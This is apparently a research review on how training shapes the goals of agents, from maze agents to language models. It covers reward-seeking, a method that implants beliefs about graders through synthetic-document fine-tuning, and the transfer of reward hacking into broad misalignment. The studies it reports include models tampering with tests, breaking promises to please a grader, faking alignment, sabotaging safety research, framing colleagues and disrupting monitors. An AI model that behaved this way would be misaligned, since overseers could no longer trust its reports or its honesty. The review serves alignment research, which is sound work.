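|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The second row shows all three effects. Diamond keeps its value from the first stage, red rises to 1.5 because it appears twice, and cross gets half the value it gets when the agent trains only on red crosses. Reversing the stages swaps the values of diamond and cross. In the last row, the goals share no features, so the order makes no difference.

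The fitted version of S also accounts for differences between features. If all the values start at zero, training on a red cross gives about two-thirds of the value to the shape and a third to the colour. With a black cross, the shape gets 87%. Training on one feature can also change the value of others. For example, training on a diamond makes circles more attractive, and training on a cross makes rings less attractive.

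### How well the model predicts

The model has 57 fitted parameters in total for all 298 agents. In 87.71% of pairs, again leaving out near-ties, it correctly predicted which object an agent would reach more often. Accuracy was 79.03% when Brown and Young ignored episodes in which the agent reached neither object, to measure only the relative preference between the two.

The table compares it with simpler versions. The first column of results is for training histories held out at random. For the second, the researchers fitted each version only to agents with one stage of training and tested it on agents with two. The numbers are average KL divergences, so lower is better.

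| Version | Held-out histories | Fitted on one stage, tested on two |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.153 | 0.185 |
| Ignores the order of stages | 0.155 | 0.202 |
| Allows no confusion between features | 0.179 | 0.207 |
| Uses only the last stage | 0.207 | 0.264 |
| Gives every outcome equal probability | 0.368 | 0.378 |

Ignoring the first stage made the predictions much worse, which is good evidence that early goals persist. Ignoring the order of the stages hardly affected predictions on held-out histories. Brown and Young conclude that order effects are real but explain only a small part of the variation in preferences, and that their model may not fully capture them. Order probably explains so little partly because it can matter only for agents trained in two stages, and mainly for those whose two goals share a feature.

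If an agent is meant to value crosses whatever their colour, the simplified model predicts that mixing colours throughout training would leave it with a weaker preference for colour than training on them in sequence. Brown and Young did not test this prediction. In the model, training on red, then blue, then black crosses gives cross a value of 1.75, but red keeps the value of 1 it gained in the first stage. Mixing the three colours gives cross 1.5 and each colour 0.5, so the shape is worth three times as much as any colour. Mixing weakens the colour preference for much the same reason that a shared policy averages out proxies that differ between tasks.

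It is unknown how far these findings extend beyond small mazes. Brown and Young used one type of network, one learning algorithm and at most two stages. Other researchers have found that the type of image-processing network they used favours shape over colour, so another type might rank the features differently. The model also assumes that an object's value is the sum of its features' values. This suits a world of coloured shapes, but it could fail for goals such as "open a chest only if you have a key", where the chest's value depends on having the key.

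## What language-model agents carry from one training task to another

Brown and Young's maze agents came to value a feature most when it appeared in both of their training goals. A language model's training tasks may have little else in common, but in all of them a grader turns the result into a reward. The grader may be a set of unit tests, a program that compares answers or another language model. If the model likewise comes to value what its tasks share, it could end up pursuing high scores from the grader instead of correct proofs, working code or honest advice.

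*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as reward-seeking to the degree that it represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards, even when users or developers want something else. The definition covers models that treat reward as an end in itself and models that treat it as a way to avoid modification.

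Reward hacking means earning a high reward by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task. It differs from reward-seeking because a model can do it out of narrow habit, using one trick it has learned for failing tests, without considering what the grader rewards. A reward-seeking model, in turn, behaves well as long as it believes the grader rewards good behaviour.

### Why many graded tasks could favour reward-seeking

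Working out what the grader rewards helps with almost any task, while knowing how to fix a particular kind of bug helps with only a few. Training therefore has many more chances to reinforce the general habit.

A simplified calculation shows the size of the effect. Let p be the probability that a model considers the grader before it answers, and let Δ be the average extra reward from doing so. A policy gradient then changes the log-odds of this habit in proportion to p(1 − p)Δ. If p is 0.01 and Δ is 0.1, one task contributes 0.00099 per unit of training. If 100 tasks reinforce this habit, they contribute 0.099 in total, while a skill that is useful in only one task is reinforced by that task alone.

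Training strengthens the habit of considering the grader only while Δ is positive. If the model learns to do the tasks equally well without this habit, Δ falls to zero. Whether and how soon this happens depends on how quickly the model learns the ordinary skills and how well they carry over between tasks.

The main objection to the argument is that a policy can earn reward without representing it, as the CoinRun agent presumably did. Højmark and colleagues accept this, and count a model as reward-seeking only if its beliefs about the grader guide what it does. The argument therefore establishes that training pushes models towards reward-seeking, but only experiments can show whether a given model has become reward-seeking.

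Language models, unlike maze agents, are at least capable of aiming for whatever the grader rewards, because they have read about reinforcement learning and can often tell what kind of test they face. In one of Højmark and colleagues' examples, a user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even numbers. A copy of OpenAI's o3 saved late in training answered 4.

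Reward-seeking is also harder to train away than most proxy goals. In CoinRun, moving the coin separated the proxy goal from the intended one, but no training task can separate doing what the grader rewards from the reward itself. A model that seeks reward and predicts its grader correctly will therefore score at least as well as one that does the right thing for its own sake.

### Giving two copies of a model opposite beliefs

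One way to test whether a model seeks reward is to describe a grader's preference in the prompt and see whether the model follows it. Højmark and colleagues found this unreliable because models often suspected they were being tested. One model chose the users' preference over the grader's because it reasoned that graders would reward it for siding with users, so it looked obedient while seeking reward.

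A model's written reasoning doesn't always reveal when it is seeking reward. On tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints discussed the grader in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at it in 39–42%. So in at least 7% of transcripts, they took such actions without mentioning the grader.

The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, instead changed the model's beliefs before the test, using synthetic document fine-tuning. This method trains a model on invented articles, memos and textbooks, all written as if some claim were true. The model then tends to act on that claim even though the prompt doesn't mention it. The procedure has four steps.

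1. Choose a harmless feature of computer code, such as single or double quotation marks around text. Invent a world in which the grader prefers one option and another authority, such as OpenAI's leadership, prefers the other.
2. Have a language model write about 4,600 documents on each authority's preference. The documents describe what the authorities want and never how AI models respond, so the model has no behaviour to imitate.
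3. Fine-tune one copy of the model on these documents, and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
4. Give both copies the same programming tasks and count how often each uses the feature.

The difference is the grader gap:

gap = R(G_f, D_¬f) − R(G_¬f, D_f)

R is the share of answers with feature f. The gap is R when the grader G prefers f and the other authority D prefers its opposite, ¬f, minus R when their preferences are reversed. A model has a gap of 1 − 0 = 1 if it always follows the grader, −1 if it always follows the other authority, and 0 if it ignores both.

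Experiments need to describe two authorities with conflicting preferences. Early experiments described only one authority's preference at a time. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European Union law preferred a certain style, concluded that the leadership must support the law, and adopted the style. A model could similarly adopt the grader's preference because it assumes that users share it. That explanation is ruled out if the model has also learned that users want the opposite.

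For most comparisons, Højmark and colleagues express the gap in log-odds:

Δ_f = logit R(G_f, D_¬f) − logit R(G_¬f, D_f), where logit R = ln[R/(1 − R)]

Measuring changes in log-odds keeps features comparable when some are already very common or very rare. A rise from 50% to 90% and a rise from 90% to 98.8% both multiply the odds by nine, so both count as an increase of 2.20, although the first is 40 percentage points and the second is 8.8.

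### The gap over the course of o3's training

The researchers applied the method to four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run that aimed to make o3 more capable and included no safety training. They used three features of coding style and four authorities: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. Covering each feature with every pair of authorities in both directions took 36 fine-tuned copies of each checkpoint. They tested each copy on 14 sets of coding tasks.

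The average gap in the grader's favour grew between the early and late checkpoints, whichever authority the researchers compared the grader with. Gaps between pairs of other authorities stayed flat or changed comparatively little. If later checkpoints were simply better at absorbing the documents, those gaps should have grown too.

The rise was uneven across tasks. It was clear and nearly steady on short Python problems and on a task where the model has to make a promise. It was smaller on coding tasks with an ethical dilemma and on longer programming exercises, and for some pairs of authorities the change was uncertain or slightly negative. The researchers don't know why. Models recalled the documents less often in some environments, so a weak result could mean that they had forgotten the beliefs rather than that they were less interested in the grader.

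### Promises kept for the grader

The choice of quotation marks matters little, so Højmark and colleagues repeated the test with honesty. One copy of each checkpoint learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Each then had to promise a supervisor not to use a particular editing tool, although it needed the tool to finish the task. The table shows how often the copies broke the promise.

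| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 | 0.75 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 | 4.21 |

The late checkpoint's honesty depended heavily on what it believed about the grader. In a second test, the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified a regulatory report. Its honesty again varied little with this belief early in training and a lot later.

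The late checkpoint already broke the promise at close to the 87% rate before the researchers gave it any documents, so learning that the grader rewards completion changed its behaviour little. Learning that the grader rewards honesty had a much larger effect. The checkpoint may already have assumed that graders mainly reward finished tasks, which would be a reasonable conclusion from its training.

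All this evidence comes from one training run of one family of models, and mostly from short programming tasks. Because the run included no safety training, the 87% isn't an estimate of how often the released o3 would break a promise. The more important result is that capability training alone widened the gap.

### Checking the measure on models with known preferences

A measure of reward-seeking should give a high reading for models known to be reward-seeking and a low one for others. Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, every version's gaps favoured the authority it had been trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader over users. The researchers attribute this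 to that version's training, partly because the original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader.

They also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained by reinforcement learning on coding tasks with exploitable tests. Both had learned to tamper with the tests instead of solving the problems. On short Python tasks, the average gap in the grader's favour for one style feature rose from 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the version that hacked. For Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, it rose from 2 points to 15. This matched Redwood's impression that gpt-oss-120b had internalised the training more.

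The documents never mentioned the exploits that these models had learned, and the style features were unrelated to those exploits. The larger gaps therefore suggest that the models had learned something more general than a few exploits. A small gap is harder to interpret, because the method worked only after many revisions to the documents and training recipe. A null result on a new model could mean either that the model isn't reward-seeking or that the training failed to instil the beliefs.

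### Does reward hacking spread from one domain to another?

If training on exploitable tasks produces a general tendency, it should also change behaviour in domains where the model had nothing to exploit. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, using coding and sycophancy, meaning here that the model abandons a correct answer when the user disagrees. Training a model to game coding tests raised its sycophancy rate from 36.2% to 58.7%, although it got no reward for sycophancy. Training on sycophancy raised the rate of gaming coding tests from 4.2% to 28.3%.

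These effects are large, but the training was unusually adversarial. Beigi and colleagues rewarded the model for finding responses that a flawed reward model overrated and for hiding them from a second network that looked for exploitation. Ordinary training does not reward such hiding. The researchers also compared the trained model with the same model before any reinforcement learning. Comparing it with a copy trained to solve the same coding problems honestly would show how much of the extra sycophancy came from the gaming itself.

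The detecting network transferred much less well than the behaviour. When Beigi and colleagues trained it on code and tested it on sycophancy or excessive length, or the other way round, it scored between 0.55 and 0.62, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Yet gaming code had the strongest effect on other domains. What spread between domains was probably not a single recognisable kind of response.

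*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* reports more modest transfer. Its four test environments rewarded models for behaviour such as complying only in certain contexts, overstating the quality of their own answers or tampering with an exposed score. The learned exploits transferred in "structured but limited ways". They also passed from a capable teacher to student models trained on its outputs, which is a concern when distilling specialists into one model. In several cases, exploits learned through reinforcement learning were harder to remove than those copied from a teacher.

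### From cheating at code to broad misalignment

A stronger claim is that learning to cheat on code makes a model misbehave in ways unrelated to scores. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, a term from a 2025 study by Betley and colleagues. They fine-tuned models to write insecure code and found that the models then gave harmful or deceptive answers to unrelated questions.

MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported the same effect from reinforcement learning in their 2025 paper *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They told a Claude model about possible exploits, either in the prompt or through synthetic documents, and trained it in exploitable coding environments from Anthropic's production training. According to later researchers, the model learned to hack, and then also sabotaged safety research, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended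 to be aligned.

In March 2026, Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce this with openly available models and tools in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They trained two Olmo 3 models and two gpt-oss models on competitive programming problems with three known exploits. When the prompt described the exploits and asked the models not to use them, all four learned to use them under most settings. When the models knew of the exploits only from documents, only the two Olmo models learned to use them.

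Broad misalignment was uneven. The table shows the percentage of misaligned responses from the Olmo models that had learned about the exploits from documents, for two training runs of each model.

| Model and run | General questions | Questions about alignment | Disrupting a monitor | Framing a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, run 1 | 2.5 | 5.5 | 4.0 | 65.0 |
| Olmo 7B, run 2 | 3.5 | 7.5 | 10.0 | 39.0 |
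| Olmo 32B, run 1 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 9.0 | 25.0 |
| Olmo 32B, run 2 | 2.7 | 1.5 | 15.0 | 15.0 |

In the last test, the model can gain influence by inventing evidence of wrongdoing against a colleague. This test accounts for most of the misalignment in three of the four runs. A 7B model trained with no exploits available also drifted slightly towards misalignment, so hacking can't fully explain that model's scores. With gpt-oss-120b, misalignment rose very little after training with hints in the prompt, and fell when Golechha and colleagues combined the hints with documents.

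Other researchers have trained gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 on a wider variety of exploitable coding tasks, without giving them hints or documents. The models hacked often, and also hacked some unfamiliar tasks, but showed almost no broad misalignment.

Jose and Stastny (2026) found the opposite in *Shallow Beliefs* with Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. They used 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests and described the possible exploits in the prompt. Models that learned to hack became clearly more misaligned across a broad set of evaluations when they started hacking, while models that never learned to hack showed no such rise.

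### Comparing the setups

| | MacDiarmid and colleagues | Golechha and colleagues | Jose and Stastny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude | Olmo 3 and gpt-oss | Llama 3.3 |
| Tasks | Anthropic's production coding tasks | Contest problems with three exploits | Problems with incorrect tests |
| How the model learned of exploits | Prompt or documents | Prompt, documents or both | Prompt, sometimes with related documents |
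| Broad misalignment | Strong | Uneven | Strong |

Differences in scoring explain part of the disagreement. Golechha and colleagues found that the Anthropic team's original automated judges marked confused or evasive answers from small models as misaligned. They replaced these judges with a stricter one and dropped two tests, which would lower the reported rates of misalignment. Jose and Stastny adapted two of the remaining tests, added a large set of simulated conversations and used different judges, so their scores aren't directly comparable.

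Golechha and colleagues suspect that three exploits were too easy to memorise, and that models forced to find new ones would develop a more general tendency. The other experiments don't support this, because Llama became broadly misaligned after training on only a few simple exploits, while the models trained on a wide variety of exploits without hints did not.

A better explanation is that misalignment spreads when the model treats its own hacking as bad behaviour. MacDiarmid and colleagues tested this with inoculation prompting, which tells the model during training that hacking is acceptable. When Jose and Stastny repeated the test, their inoculated models hacked as much as models trained without the prompt, but ended up about as well aligned as models that had never hacked. Since the tasks and rewards were the same, the difference in alignment must come from how the prompt presented hacking.

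This could also explain why the choice of model matters. The gpt-oss models showed little broad misalignment in any of these experiments, and Golechha and colleagues suggest that some open models associate hacking with wrongdoing less strongly than Claude does. However, they saw no clear benefit from inoculation. In their test on the 7B Olmo model, misalignment was highest with inoculation prompts on two of the evaluations, but the test was weak because that model had little misalignment to prevent.

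In Golechha and colleagues' runs, a stronger KL penalty, which discourages the model from departing from the original, led to more cases where the model wrote reasoning about solving the problem honestly and then cheated anyway. Broad misalignment was also lower in these runs. The researchers are tentative about this because they did few runs, and a model whose reasoning looks honest may just be harder to catch.

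Reward hacking can lead to broad misalignment, but it does not always do so. Broad misalignment is also distinct from reward-seeking. Training on exploitable tasks made gpt-oss-120b much more responsive to graders, but similar training did not make it malicious. A developer who tests only for malice could miss a model that behaves well only because it expects to be graded.

### A small amount of training on good behaviour

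If bad habits can spread from a narrow set of tasks, good ones might too. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues tested this at OpenAI in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (June 2026). They chose 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness, openness to correction and care about irreversible risks. A language model then wrote conversations that put each trait under pressure in 12 domains, such as health, law and engineering, along with criteria for grading the answers.

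In one example, a manager wants the status lights on 620 warehouse robots to look brighter within 50 minutes, before an important visitor arrives. This would require updating the robots' firmware while most of them are working. A good response is to look for a way to avoid the update, or to update only a few robots that are charging and prepare to reverse the change.

The researchers trained one model on a mixture of 5% this data and 95% ordinary reinforcement learning data. They trained a baseline on ordinary data alone, from the same starting point and with the same amount of computing. On new conversations of the same kind, the trait-trained model scored 0.607 on average and the baseline scored 0.406.

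The trait-trained model also did better on 44 of 53 other evaluations, including tests of deception, reward hacking, safety and health. The average improvement was 9.1 percentage points. After correction for multiple comparisons, 30 improvements and 3 declines were statistically significant. The published error bars reflect variation between test samples, not between repeated training runs.

A separate experiment trained a model with trait data from health conversations only. The model beat the baseline on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health, by an average of 11.3 points. On impossible coding tasks, where a higher score means less cheating, it scored 40.0%, compared with 13.6% for the baseline. Another model, trained on every domain except health and science, still improved on health evaluations. Overlap between training and test topics therefore can't explain the gains.

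Jagadeesh and colleagues checked several other explanations:

- The conversations alone might have helped. But when the researchers kept them and rewarded general helpfulness instead of the traits, none of the ten evaluations they checked improved significantly. With rewards for the traits, seven did.
- The model might simply refuse more often. It did refuse 23.9% of requests on the alignment evaluations, compared with 13.2% for the baseline, and refusals in everyday chat rose from 1.5% to 2.7%. Among cases where neither model refused, however, the trait-trained model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations.
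- Good behaviour might have cost ability. Instead, the trait-trained model matched or beat the baseline on all four tests of capability and instruction following, including a rise from 23.4% to 30.5% on a software engineering benchmark.

The gains also persisted when a prompt told the models to act as a bad medical adviser. The trait-trained model's average score on health evaluations fell by 0.119, compared with 0.251 for the baseline. A prompt encouraging careful advice helped both models about equally, so the trait-trained model had not become unresponsive to instructions in general.

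It also resisted later fine-tuning on bad medical advice better than a model that had not yet had any reinforcement learning. The researchers acknowledge that this comparison can't show whether the trait data or reinforcement learning in general made the difference.

### Good character or a better guess about the grader?

A grader applied the criteria for the trait data, and every other task had a grader too. A reward-seeking model could learn from these criteria that graders often check for honesty and caution, and then behave honestly and cautiously whenever it expects a grade. Its scores on alignment evaluations would rise, because those are graded too. Højmark and colleagues raise the general worry that alignment training may change a model's beliefs about what earns reward without changing its underlying preferences.

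Most of the checks by Jagadeesh and colleagues don't distinguish the two explanations. Replacing the trait rewards with rewards for helpfulness removes both the training in good character and the evidence that graders value honesty, so both explanations predict that the gains will disappear. Excluding refusals doesn't distinguish them either, since a reward-seeking model can give an honest answer as easily as it can refuse.

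The health-only experiment is more informative. If a model tracked each kind of grader separately, learning how graders score medical conversations should not make it cheat less on code, especially when the other 95% of its training matched the baseline's. The drop in cheating therefore counts against this narrow form of reward-seeking, but the model could still have formed a broad belief that all graders look for honesty.

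Jagadeesh and colleagues also considered whether the model had learned to recognise tests. Sixteen of the 53 evaluations used data from real use of OpenAI's products, and the trait-trained model did better on 14 of them, so at least some of the improvement extends to realistic requests. But the average improvement on those 16 was 3.6 points. For the overall average to be 9.1, the average improvement on the other 37 must have been about 11.5 points, roughly three times as much. This gap would be expected if the model behaved better when it suspected a test, but it could also mean that the baseline already did well on real conversations, or that artificial tests exaggerate differences.

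The opposite-beliefs method could distinguish between the explanations more directly. A tester would apply it to both the trait-trained model and its baseline, using tasks in which honesty conflicts with completing the task. The expected results differ for each explanation.

| What guides the model | Honesty when the grader rewards it and developers want completion | Honesty when the grader rewards completion and developers want honesty |
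|---|---|---|
| Honesty itself | High | High |
| The grader | High | Low |
| The developers | Low | High |

The late o3 checkpoint kept its promise 91% of the time in the first situation and 13% in the second, which fits the row for the grader. If trait training makes the model honest, the 13% should rise much closer to 91%. If it only teaches the model that graders reward honesty, documents describing a different grader should undo most of the improvement. Neither team reports such a test on a trait-trained model.

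A tester could also intervene inside the network. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic found that Claude Fable 5 has an internal representation of its grader, and that suppressing this representation changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training. If a trait-trained model stayed just as honest after a tester suppressed the same kind of representation, that would be good evidence that its honesty doesn't depend on expecting a grade.

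A model can express an implanted belief that has little influence on what it learns later, so results from implanted beliefs need some care. Jose and Stastny trained Llama on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws. The model then spoke favourably of hacking, even when challenged. But when it learned to hack, it became more misaligned than models without the documents, scoring 0.37 to 0.55 per run compared with 0.25 to 0.36. The documents had not broken the link between hacking and bad behaviour.

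The grader test requires less of the documents because it measures behaviour straight after fine-tuning, not after further training. Even so, documents about a grader that penalises honesty might fail to override what trait training taught the model about graders. The model would then stay honest in both situations and look as if it valued honesty for its own sake, so the tester should ask it what the grader in each test rewards and check that its answers match the documents.
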